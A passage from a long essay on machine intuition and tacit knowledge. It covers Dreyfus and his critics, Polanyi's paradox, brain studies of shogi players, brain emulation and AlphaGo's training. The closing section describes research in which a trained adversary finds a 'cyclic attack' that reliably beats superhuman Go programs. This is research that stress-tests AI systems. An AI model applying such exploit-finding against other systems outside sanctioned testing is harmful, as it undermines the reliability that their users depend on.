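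Papert's last general complaint was that Dreyfus relied on introspection. Being human does not feel like being a computer, or like what people imagine that to be, but the feeling is poor evidence about how the brain works. A clear blue sky looks smooth even though the retina is a mosaic of separate cells. Dreyfus discussed a well-known illusion in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and wrote that a machine scanning the lines point by point would simply perceive them as equal. According to Papert, some existing programs were subject to an illusion in the same direction, because a program has to examine the space around a line to identify it. He added that the cause might be different in people.

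Papert's replies weaken the case that computers can never have tacit judgement, but they do not show that computers can have it. He admitted that he could not yet show a machine recognising family resemblances, which Dreyfus had said machines could not do. He was also a little unfair to Dreyfus, who did say in one passage that only experiment could show how far clever programming would go. Dreyfus nevertheless concluded that the limit was near and, for everyday situations, absolute, and his evidence did not support that.

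### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

One part of Dreyfus's case does not depend on the state of programming in 1965. People act sensibly in situations that no rulebook covers, so it seems a machine following rules could not do the same. Turing had examined this idea as "the argument from informality of behaviour", and agreed that nobody can write rules for every eventuality. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. Perhaps it is safest to stop, but stopping may cause some further difficulty later.

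Turing denied that the lack of a complete set of rules for what people should do shows that they are not machines. The argument confuses rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are instructions that a person can be conscious of and act on, such as "stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Something is a machine if laws of behaviour govern it, whether or not it has rules of conduct. The lack of a complete rulebook for driving therefore leaves open whether drivers are machines.

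A critic would also have to show that there are no complete laws of behaviour. Turing thought nobody could ever show this, because failing to find a law after a long search does not prove that there isn't one. He had written a small program for a computer in Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another. The program followed exact laws, but he defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a new number.

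The distinction also applies to software. A learned model follows exact rules in its arithmetic without containing a rule of conduct for each situation, much as Turing's driver obeys the laws of physiology. Turing showed that the absence of statable rules is no reason to think that such a system can't have good judgement in unforeseen cases, though he did not prove that it could.

### Polanyi's paradox and learning from examples

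The economist David Autor named Polanyi's paradox in a 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. He wanted to know why computers had replaced so many clerks and production workers but relatively few managers, cooks or cleaners. He argued that clerical work often follows procedures that somebody can write down, while cleaning a cluttered room or managing a team demands flexibility and common sense, which people have but cannot spell out for a programmer.

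As an argument about what machines can do, the paradox assumes that software can use only knowledge that someone has stated. Autor knew that this was ceasing to be true, and he described two ways round the problem. Engineers could simplify the surroundings until the task needed no judgement, or have machines infer the unstated rules from examples. He found the results of machine learning in 2014 very uneven, so he expected the paradox to matter for some time.

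Turing had recommended learning for a practical reason. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that about sixty people working at that speed for fifty years might write a program able to pass as a person in written conversation, if they never threw anything away. He thought it would be quicker to write a program like a child's mind and teach it. He expected that the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the pupil. The teacher doesn't need to put her knowledge into words. She only has to recognise a good answer, which people with tacit knowledge can usually do.

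Training also offers a way out of Dreyfus's regress. He assumed that someone had to tell the program which features of a problem were essential, or else write another program to decide. Training adjusts the influence of each feature according to whether it improves the model's answers. Dreyfus had tried to rule this out by saying that learning a language already requires the three human abilities. But language models now interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen correctly, and their designers did not write those abilities into them.

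Polanyi also made an argument about discovery, based on a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. A person who knows the answer has no need to look for it, and one who doesn't know it would not recognise it. As Chuma and colleagues explain, Polanyi concluded that a scientist must have a tacit sense of the solution before finding it. Simon replied in 1976 that the searcher needs only a way to produce candidates and a test for whether one is a solution. For example, a mathematician can say exactly what would settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, without knowing whether it is true.

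Simon believed that the search would be guided by rules of thumb that people can state. Chuma and colleagues argue that he was right about the test but wrong about the guide. In programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, the rules determine who has won, but a trained network judges which moves to consider, and its builders cannot state the basis of its judgements. On this reading, tacit judgement has moved from the person to the software, so Polanyi was right that it is hard to put into words, but a machine can still have it.

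Learning weakens the paradox most where examples are plentiful or there is a clear test of success. The effect is much smaller where people disagree about what counts as a good answer, or where the answer becomes clear only decades later. A committee choosing which line of research to fund has no rulebook and no quick way to check its decisions, and a model trained on those decisions would also learn the committee's mistakes.

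### Knowledge that lives in a community

Better training methods might not remove Collins's reason for doubt. He distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. He thinks machines can reproduce the bodily kind, but that a person acquires the collective kind only by living in a society. Chuma and colleagues report that in 1990 he said expert systems, a kind of rule-based program, could not hold collective knowledge. In 2018 he made a similar claim about deep learning, the method behind most learned models. He accepted that it was good at recognising patterns from precedents, but denied that it gave a machine social understanding.

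His 2026 paper with Thorne applies this to language models and science. Researchers cannot read everything in their field, so they must decide which papers to take seriously. According to Chuma and colleagues, Collins and Thorne hold that these decisions depend on what experts say to one another in small, closed groups, which language models cannot currently access. They also argue that much of these models' apparent progress comes from people writing down and formalising what they had previously only said, so the intelligence lies with the people.

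The key premise is that taking part in a community is the only way to get its tacit knowledge. Critics can accept that scientists' conversations matter and still question this. Emails, reviews and recorded meetings preserve some of those conversations, and a laboratory could let a model listen to the rest. The claim as Chuma and colleagues report it includes the word "currently", and a model that lacks access now may be able to learn once it has it. Collins could answer that a listener who has no standing in the group, and nothing to lose by a bad judgement, would not learn what a member learns. Settling this would take a test in which models with and without such access judged new papers, and later work in the field showed which judgements were sound.

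Céline Budding's 2025 argument that large language models can have tacit knowledge seems to contradict Collins, but she means something different by the term. She takes her definition from the philosopher Martin Davies, who set three conditions for a system to contain knowledge that it cannot state. An observer must be able to describe the system's internal states as being about something, those states must have a structure that the system's processing responds to, and a single internal cause must produce all the behaviour that the knowledge explains. A model would meet the last condition for the fact that Paris is the capital of France if the same internal structure produced its answers to many differently worded questions about France, but not if each answer came from a separate stored phrase. Davies thought that neural networks could not meet the conditions, but Budding argues that large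 language models can.

Researchers can investigate Budding's claim by examining and altering the inside of a model, without considering its relations with people, which are the subject of Collins's claim. Both could be right, because a language model might hold a great deal of unstated knowledge in Davies's sense and still lack the judgement that a scientist picks up from colleagues. The dispute matters more for knowing when a joke will offend, which depends heavily on a community, than for sensing that a floor is about to collapse, which depends mainly on how buildings burn.

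### Three arguments that claim to be proofs

Other writers think they can rule out machine intelligence by formal reasoning. The oldest such argument that people still discuss is Lucas's claim that mathematicians can see truths that no machine can prove. It fails unless the mathematician knows that the system meant to model her mind is consistent (see the previous section).

For any formal system F that includes arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". A mathematician can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that too. She has an advantage over a machine that follows F only if she also knows that F is consistent. Penrose's version of the argument concludes that mathematicians do not rely on any procedure that they could know to be sound. They could still rely on a procedure that is unreliable in places or too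 complicated for anyone to check, and learned models are procedures of that sort. Turing expected a machine that had learned its skills to be fallible, since a learned process never gives complete certainty.

Both men's arguments also assume that people are free of the limits that apply to machines. Papert noted that no computer can decide in general whether a statement of formal logic is valid, and that no human can either. Even if Lucas were right, his conclusion would concern a very special kind of mathematical insight and not a firefighter's hunch, which does not involve proving anything about the consistency of arithmetic.

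*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, argues that nobody could find a machine with human-like thought by learning from data in a feasible amount of time. The paper imagines an engineer in ideal conditions, who has examples of situations paired with what people do in them and may use any learning method. She must find a program, within a set length, that fits human behaviour at least slightly better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that a method that could do this in general, without the time required growing out of control as situations become more complex, would also give a quick way to tell data that some short program fits perfectly from data that no short program fits better than chance. Theorists believe that no such quick way exists. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that thinking may be a form of computation, so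 they do not claim that a machine with human-like thought is impossible in principle.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in the same year that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. A problem can be intractable in general and still be easy in the cases that people care about. The proof allows for pairings of situations and behaviour that follow no pattern a learner could use, but human behaviour is one particular pairing, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard ones. He added that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the assumptions built into a particular learning system, because a system can learn much faster when its assumptions suit the data. A child learns to speak from a few years of examples, presumably because evolution has prepared her brain for the kind of thing she will hear. Kahneman and Klein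 similarly argued that people acquire sound intuitions only where the environment is regular.

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, uses the theory of complex systems to argue that no computer can emulate human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith describe intelligence as a capacity of the brain and body together, which form a complex system whose parts interact in ways that keep changing and whose surroundings constantly affect it. They argue that mathematicians cannot write equations that predict such a system adequately, and that a computer can only run what somebody has expressed mathematically. They accept that software can do very well at narrower tasks where the data are regular.

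Landgrebe and Smith's account of complex systems gives good reason to doubt exact emulation, and it resembles Sandberg and Bostrom's warning that emulation fails if the brain has no level below which detail stops mattering. But their argument also assumes that a machine must model the human system to do what humans do, and this is disputed. The computer in Turing's pi example did not predict the analyser's next answer, and a program can play good chess without predicting what any grandmaster would do. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that conversation and everyday judgement are more like the whole of human life than like chess. Whether a machine could manage them would then depend on how much regularity they contain, which a general theorem about complex systems doesn't establish.

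### How good are the grounds for "never"?

A valid proof is the best ground for an impossibility claim, but it covers only what its definitions cover. Gödel's theorem is beyond dispute, and so is the result that no computer can decide the validity of every logical statement. The difficulty starts when someone adds a premise about people to either result. Van Rooij and colleagues have a theorem about learning in general, and they need a further argument to apply it to human behaviour. Anyone who uses a proof in this debate has to show that the ability it rules out is what people mean by intuition, and that people have that ability.

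Some claims that AI will never do something are secure because of what the words mean. In De Gruyter's *What Artificial Intelligence Will Never Be Able to Achieve*, the philosopher László Kovács considers a man who visits a sick friend in hospital. Kovács argues that the visit means something because the man gives up part of a limited life to make it, and that a robot has no such life to give. He may well be right, but his argument concerns what a visit expresses, and a robot could still notice before the nurses did that the friend was getting worse.

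Physical limits mean that no computer will ever work through every possible game of chess, because there are far too many. Such limits are very reliable for a stated method and amount of computation, but they don't show what other methods can do. They also apply to brains, which have limited energy and fairly slow parts, so a physical limit that ruled out human-level intuition in every machine would rule it out in people too.

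Repeated failure is weaker evidence that machines will never be able to do something. Papert distinguished four barriers to building an intelligent robot: things that no finite machine can do, gaps in current theory, lack of money, and lack of talented people. Only the first would justify saying "never", and failure alone doesn't show which barrier is responsible. When Dreyfus compared the slow progress of machines that read print with the rapid progress of the moon programme, Papert answered that the moon programme's research budget was about 10,000 times larger. Failures count for more when many groups have tried different methods with ample resources, and for much more when someone can explain why they all failed.

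Introspection is weaker evidence. A chess player's report that a rook caught his eye is useful data about his experience, and Dreyfus fairly used such a report to object to one theory of chess. But the report cannot show what the player's brain did beforehand, let alone what a machine with a different design would have to do.

The weakest argument is that nobody can imagine how a machine would exercise tacit judgement. Bar-Hillel relied on it when he wrote, in a passage Dreyfus quotes, that no "existing or imaginable program" could find the right meaning of "pen". Dreyfus also quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who reviewed pattern recognition at about the same time and pointed out that no program could invent its own features to look for, so a programmer had to supply them. They could "barely guess" how anyone would overcome this, but they treated it as a problem that somebody might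 solve.

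## What brain studies show so far

Dreyfus had only the chess player's own account of noticing an undefended rook. Neuroscientists can now take coarse scans of people's brains as they make such judgements, and can map small brains cell by cell. Both kinds of work are relevant to the claim that machines will have intuition once people understand the brain.

### Shogi players in a scanner

In 2011 Xiaohong Wan, Keiji Tanaka and colleagues at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, published brain scans of people solving puzzles in shogi, or Japanese chess. *The Neural System of Postdecision Evaluation in Rostral Frontal Cortex* (Wan, Cheng and Tanaka, 2016) describes the set-up. Seventeen professionals and 17 strong amateurs lay in a scanner that tracks blood flow, which increases where nerve cells are busy. A checkmate puzzle appeared for one second, and the player then had two seconds to choose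 the best first move from four options. The solutions took 7 to 15 moves, too many to work out in that time, and the puzzles were new, so few players could answer from memory. In comparison trials the board held only the opponent's pieces, and the player had to find the king. Later, each player retried 30 puzzles he had failed, with up to eight seconds to think.

RIKEN reported that quick puzzles activated part of the professionals' caudate nucleus, which lies deep beneath the cortex, but longer puzzles did not. The professionals' precuneus, a region towards the back of the cortex, was also active when they looked at shogi positions. According to RIKEN, activity in the two regions was strongly correlated while they chose a move. The researchers proposed that years of training perfect a circuit between the regions that helps experts recognise the state of the game and choose the next move.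 Medical Xpress' *Chess experts use brain differently than amateurs* (2011) quotes the researchers' definition of an intuitive move as one that comes to mind "quickly and automatically without conscious search". This definition is close to Simon's idea of recognition and leaves out the feeling of a hunch.

Reports differ on whether the amateurs showed this caudate activity. Medical Xpress quotes the researchers as finding none, while Scientific American's *Intuition May Reveal Where Expertise Resides in the Brain* describes it as weaker and less reliable than in the professionals. A press release from the University of Electro-Communications (2012) also describes a difference in strength. Researchers usually count a region as active only if its signal passes a statistical threshold, so a news report can describe a weak response as no response.

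The professionals might have had unusual brains before they ever played. Tanaka said in HealthDay's *Experts' Brains Work Differently Than Amateurs'* that their caudate nuclei were no larger than the amateurs'. His group then had 19 beginners practise a simplified game on a five-by-five board for about 40 minutes a day over 15 weeks, and scanned them near the start and at the end. According to the abstract reprinted in MindBlog's *Brain correlates of developing intuition* (2013), caudate activity grew as the beginners got better at finding a good move quickly, and those with more activity performed better. This is fairly good evidence that practice produces the change, at least for a small game with exact rules.

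Recognition also seems to happen in stages. In *Quick concurrent responses to global and local cognitive information underlie intuitive understanding*, Nakatani and Yamaguchi (2014) showed shogi experts real game positions and random arrangements of pieces. About 200 milliseconds after a board appeared, an area at the side of the brain responded to both kinds, but a frontal area responded only to real positions. By about 700 milliseconds, the side of the brain and an area further back were also responding only to real positions.

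Klein's fire commanders checked a plan after it came to mind, and Wan and colleagues found something similar in the shogi players. Areas at the front of the brain became active only after a player had chosen an answer. These areas were more active when he was less sure, and more active again when the researchers asked him to rethink the puzzle. The players got no feedback, so this activity reflects their own doubt rather than the discovery of a mistake.

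These studies show which parts of a professional's brain are active, but not what the cells there are doing. The smallest block of tissue that the 2011 scans could distinguish measured 3.75 by 3.75 by 5.5 millimetres, which in human cortex contains roughly a million nerve cells. The study shows that two regions work together when an expert sees a move, but it doesn't provide a procedure that an engineer could copy. Tanaka wanted to continue the research in monkeys or other primates, because scientists can use a wider range of methods on them.

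### Hunches in a card game

The best-known experiment on gut feelings is the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues devised at the University of Iowa. A player picks 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks without knowing how the decks differ. According to *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, two of the decks offer large wins but lose an average of $250 over ten cards, while the other two offer smaller wins but gain $250. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks. They begin to express hunches about the decks after about 50 cards and become certain later, according to *Working Memory in the Processing of the Iowa Gambling Task*. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead, do not make this shift.

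In 1997 Bechara and colleagues measured how much the players sweated and stopped the game at intervals to ask what they knew. Before healthy players could say what was wrong with the bad decks, they had begun to sweat when about to reach for one and had begun to avoid them. The patients showed no such reaction. Damasio explained this with his somatic marker hypothesis. According to the survey *Unconscious knowledge*, this scientific version of "gut feeling" holds that the brain stores a link between a situation and the bodily state that went with it, and that a similar situation later calls up the same kind of emotion, which steers the choice.

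Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task in 2004 with more detailed questions. They found that by the time players chose well, most could already report which decks were better. Bechara's team had asked broad questions, which may have missed what the players knew. If so, the experiment does not show that players' bodies responded to the difference between the decks before the players were aware of it. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* counts their critique among the most prominent.

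Missing bodily signals are only one possible explanation for the patients' poor results. The bad decks pay more at first, so a player who is slow to give up an early preference will also do badly. A 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, rejects the idea that decisions normally pass through a bodily response. The hypothesis is hard to refute by measuring bodily responses, because Damasio allows the brain to skip the bodily change and act as if it had happened.

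Someone who wants a machine to match human performance does not need to settle this dispute. On either account, players learn from wins and losses to expect trouble from certain decks, and a program can learn that too. The dispute matters more to those who, like van Otterdijk, think that emotion contributes to intuition. The 1997 result seemed to support them strongly, but it is now contested.

### How researchers map a brain

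Copying the process would take far finer detail than a scanner provides. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. Brain emulation is based on the connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections.

To map the wiring of an animal's brain, researchers preserve the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and follows each nerve fibre from slice to slice. People then correct its mistakes, such as ending a fibre too early or merging two into one. The images must show details of about 10 to 20 nanometres because the gap between neurons at a synapse, where one signals to another, is only 20 to 30 nanometres wide.

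A connectome leaves out much of what determines behaviour. It shows that two neurons connect, and the size or number of their synapses gives a rough idea of how strongly, but nobody can yet measure that strength from the images. Electron microscopes also reveal little about which chemicals a cell releases or which receptors its neighbours have. They don't capture neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift beyond the synapses and act on distant cells for minutes or hours. A connectome also records only one moment, while a living brain strengthens, weakens, adds and removes connections as it learns. Intuition built on experience depends on those changes.

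A newer method, expansion microscopy, may fill some of the gaps. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, so that fine detail becomes visible under an ordinary light microscope while chemical labels remain in place. E11 Bio, a research organisation, has combined this method with protein "barcodes" that give neurons distinct signatures. In a small piece of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing about eight times more accurate.

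### From worm to human

The table gives the neuron counts from Zanichelli and colleagues, with the size of each step worked out from them.

| Brain or sample | Neurons | Size of the step | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* | 300 | Starting point | Complete, for several individuals |
| Brain of an adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | About 470 times the worm | Complete and corrected by people |
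| One cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | About 120,000 | Slightly fewer than the fly | Traced by software, with a small part corrected |
| Whole mouse brain | About 70 million | About 500 times the fly | None |
| Whole human brain | About 86 billion | About 1,200 times the mouse | None |

A human has nearly 290 million times as many neurons as the worm. Neuron counts also understate the jump from insects to mammals. The fly map published in 2024 contains more than 50 million synapses, or around 360 per neuron. In the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex published in 2025, software found 523 million synapses among fewer neurons than in the fly map, or more than 4,000 per neuron.

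The fly map took about 33 person-years of correction. In the mouse sample, people had corrected just over 1,700 axons, the long output fibres of neurons, by January 2025. Researchers have also imaged about one cubic millimetre of human cortex from a patient having epilepsy surgery. The sample is less than a millionth of the brain, and its images took up 1.4 million gigabytes. The original release included 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000, and experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would take about 150 million person-years of full-time work.

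### What the fly simulation gets right

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned the fly map into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rules. Incoming signals push its voltage up or down, the voltage leaks away over time, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. The map supplied the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Earlier predictions of each neuron's chemical messenger determined whether it excited or inhibited the neurons it connects to.

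The only number left to adjust was the strength of one synapse, which the model treats as equal everywhere in the brain. Shiu and colleagues set it using a known reaction to sugar. They chose the value at which stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a neuron that helps to extend the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

They then stimulated other taste neurons in the model, and touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, and compared the results with experiments on real flies in which researchers had recorded, activated or silenced the same cells. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91 per cent of 164 predictions were correct. The model also indicated that one group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, which was not previously known. Another study used the model to help identify how flies stop walking in different circumstances.

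Philip Shiu co-wrote the 2025 report, so its praise for his model is not independent. Most of the predictions also concern feeding and antenna grooming, which biologists already understood well, and the researchers had used the feeding circuit to set the model's one adjustable number. Even so, a model with only one adjustable number could easily have failed most of these tests. Its success suggests that the wiring alone determines much of how a fly reacts to a taste or a touch.

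The model is much less informative about behaviour that depends on the fly's state or history. A real fly's brain is always active, but the model's neurons are silent until stimulated, and nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain at its normal resting activity. The model also has no body, omits the direct electrical connections between cells, and treats dopamine and similar chemicals as simple excitation. Real flies learn from losing fights and from rejection in courtship, but the model cannot learn because its synapses never change.

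Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model from a map of the wiring in part of the fly's visual system. They trained it to detect movement in film clips by adjusting unknown properties of the cells. The model's cells came to respond much as the fly's own motion-sensing cells do. Much of this similarity disappeared when the researchers scrambled the wiring or the division into exciting and inhibiting connections, so training alone did not replace the information in the map.

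Simulations on the scale of the human brain are much further from biology. Lu and colleagues ran a network of 86 billion simulated neurons on more than 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They had no human connectome, so they estimated the wiring from brain scans and tuned the network to reproduce other scans. The result shows that computers can handle a network of that size, but not that it works like a brain.

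### How to judge a claim to have emulated an animal

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches what the original does, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but will probably make something up if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or lack it. They reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90 per cent of the neurons.

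A lifelike animation is weak evidence that an animal has been emulated. In 2025, Vaxenburg and colleagues built a detailed virtual fly that walks, flies and makes sharp turns like a real one. They controlled it with an artificial network trained by imitation and by trial and error, not with a map of a fly's brain. A model would be better evidence if it predicted what real animals do after researchers silence particular neurons, including neurons that nobody had tested when the model was built.

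### Why nobody has fully simulated the worm

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the worm's connectome in 1986 after about 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing fibres by hand on printed photographs. No complete simulation has followed, which suggests that a map alone is not enough. A volunteer project called OpenWorm has been working on one since 2011, and its model can reproduce basic crawling. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, includes 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons and moves through a virtual environment towards an attractive chemical in the worm's typical zigzag.

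One obstacle is that the map does not give the cells' electrical properties. Researchers have to measure these by dissecting a worm and attaching a fine glass tube to one cell at a time, and they have done this for only a small part of the nervous system. OpenWorm filled gaps with values from other species. The BAAIWorm team checked models of five neurons against measurements and inferred the rest.

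The worm also relies heavily on chemicals that travel outside the wiring. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and watched how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often took routes that the connectome would not predict. Biologists have matched hundreds of the worm's neuropeptides with the receptors they act on, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that accounts for neuropeptides.

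The worm's neural activity is also hard to record because the worm bends constantly. The best recordings of freely moving worms follow about 150 neurons in the head for 16 minutes, with fewer than two measurements a second. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting about two minutes would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The map doesn't fit every worm exactly either. White's team assembled it from five animals, and as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

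Some of the delay comes from how scientists organise the work. No single laboratory has all the necessary skills, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. In 2023, Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating every neuron in the worm and measuring the effects, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. The history of worm research gives good reason not to expect a working emulation soon after researchers finish mapping a brain. It is poor evidence that emulation is impossible, because researchers can name the measurements they lack.

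### A chip that scientists already understood

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether neuroscientists' usual methods would explain how a brain works if they had the full map and could record every cell. They used the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip found in early Apple and Atari machines. Engineers know how the chip works at every level, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods gave the right answer. They simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing, and had it run the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

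Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did something similar to a simulated chip running video games, disabling its transistors one at a time, and found some whose loss stopped only one game. Each of these transistors does a small general job, such as part of an addition, that only that game happened to need, so it would be wrong to call them the transistors for *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the picture. Some seemed to respond to particular levels of brightness, though none has the job of registering it. The methods found real patterns but did not show how the chip fetches instructions, stores numbers and carries out a program.

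A chip might be a harsh test of methods for studying brains. Many brain functions survive the loss of single cells, and some brain regions specialise, which is why a stroke can leave a patient unable to recognise faces. Methods that mislead on a chip could work better on brain tissue. But the chip result is a reason for caution about the shogi study, because activity in the caudate nucleus during a quick move does not prove that the region's function is intuition.

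Scientists who say they have "understood" a brain could mean that they know how it is organised or why it is organised that way, a distinction Sandberg and Bostrom drew. Jonas and Kording's simulated chip ran the games correctly using an accurate wiring diagram and accurate rules for each transistor, but their methods did not explain what the parts accomplish together. An engineer would need that explanation to build the same ability into a machine of a different design. A complete connectome with good measurements of its cells would bring scientists much closer to a working copy of the brain than to such an explanation.

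### What a human emulation would cost, and when it might come

The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that rate, a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain about $8.6 trillion. Mammals' neurons are larger and more branched, so they would cost more to map with today's methods, although better software could lower the price a lot. In 2023, manual correction still made up more than 95 per cent of the cost of such projects. Zanichelli and colleagues say that newer automatic methods can reduce the cost of correction to about that of taking the images, at least for samples of around a cubic millimetre.

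Imaging is also slow. A project led by the Allen Institute, an American research organisation, is using two powerful microscopes over five years to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, 2 to 3 per cent of the whole. Imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes. For a human brain, the report cites an estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes running at once for ten years at present speeds. The images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes, before compression.

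Recording the activity is harder still. Nobody has yet recorded 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing individual cells. Light scatters in brain tissue, which limits microscopes to the outer millimetre or so of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such a recording of a whole human brain as "permanently out of reach", based on the physical limits of known methods. Elsewhere they limit the claim to current and foreseeable technology, which is easier to defend.

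If they are right, scientists will have to infer what a human brain's cells do from their structure and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues propose first learning to do this in worms, young zebrafish and flies, where researchers can both map the brain and record its activity, and then applying the method to mammals. In 2025 they expected the first corrected map of a young zebrafish's brain, which has about 100,000 neurons, within one to two years. They estimate that a full mouse programme would cost from $100 million to billions of dollars, and think a successful mouse emulation would probably trigger large investment in a human one.

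Predicting when a human brain could be emulated would require a forecast of when scientists will be able to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. The falling price of brain maps helps little with that forecast, since scientists have had a map of the worm's nervous system for 40 years and still haven't measured most of its neurons' behaviour.

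## Experiments on judgement learned from examples

Engineers train models on records of people's choices, without first mapping the human brain, then compare the models' choices with human choices left out of the training. These experiments measure how much skilled judgement software can learn when nobody has written down the reasons behind it.

### How AlphaGo learned to propose moves

The best-known example is AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to nil in October 2015. No program had previously beaten a professional at the full game without a head start, and many people had thought this was at least a decade away. Dreyfus had thought a digital computer had little chance at Go because there are too many possibilities to work through. He was right about the number of possibilities, since a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn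 and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the program AlphaGo plays Go. The part closest to intuition is its policy network, a neural network that takes in the board as a 19 by 19 grid and gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the human player's move in each of 30 million positions from games on an online server.

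The network's top-ranked move matched the expert's 57.0 per cent of the time on positions it had not seen before, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier result from another group. It still reached 55.7 per cent when DeepMind gave it only the stones and the previous moves, without the extra descriptions of the position that programmers had prepared or any guidance on what makes a move promising.

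To train the network to win rather than just imitate people, DeepMind had a copy of it play against earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves the copy had played more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. The refined copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games. It also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which played at the level of a fairly good amateur. The copy used no lookahead, although Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations before each move. An earlier network that had learned only from human games won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi. Training on wins and losses probably explains much of that difference.

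DeepMind trained another network, the value network, to estimate who would win from a given position. It was first trained on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised how particular games had ended. Its average error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself, and the two errors became nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

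In a match, AlphaGo combined these quick judgements with search. The policy network proposed moves, and the program followed the promising ones through possible continuations. It scored the positions it reached by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of quickly playing the game out to the end. With five seconds per move, AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also won 77 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program, when Crazy Stone was given four free moves at the start.

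In Klein's account, a plan also comes to mind for a fire commander, who then checks it. Silver and colleagues thought AlphaGo's approach "perhaps closer to how humans play" than that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, because AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions. They also found that the network trained on human moves worked better inside the search than a stronger copy refined through practice. They guessed that people consider a variety of promising moves, while practice had pushed the copy towards a single best one. These similarities are in the order of the steps, and they explain little about how either a person or the network picks out promising moves.

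### How strong Go programs lose

Later Go programs became far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a simple way to beat them. The researchers trained an opponent, or adversary, solely to defeat KataGo, the strongest open-source program. The adversary learned from its own moves in repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it could query KataGo's network to see how it would probably reply.

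The adversary found what Wang and colleagues call the cyclic attack. KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, the adversary surrounds the ring, and KataGo defends the ring too late. The adversary won 97 per cent of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that searched 4,096 steps per move, and a stronger adversary could win even when KataGo searched ten million steps. Yet amateurs easily beat the original adversary. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

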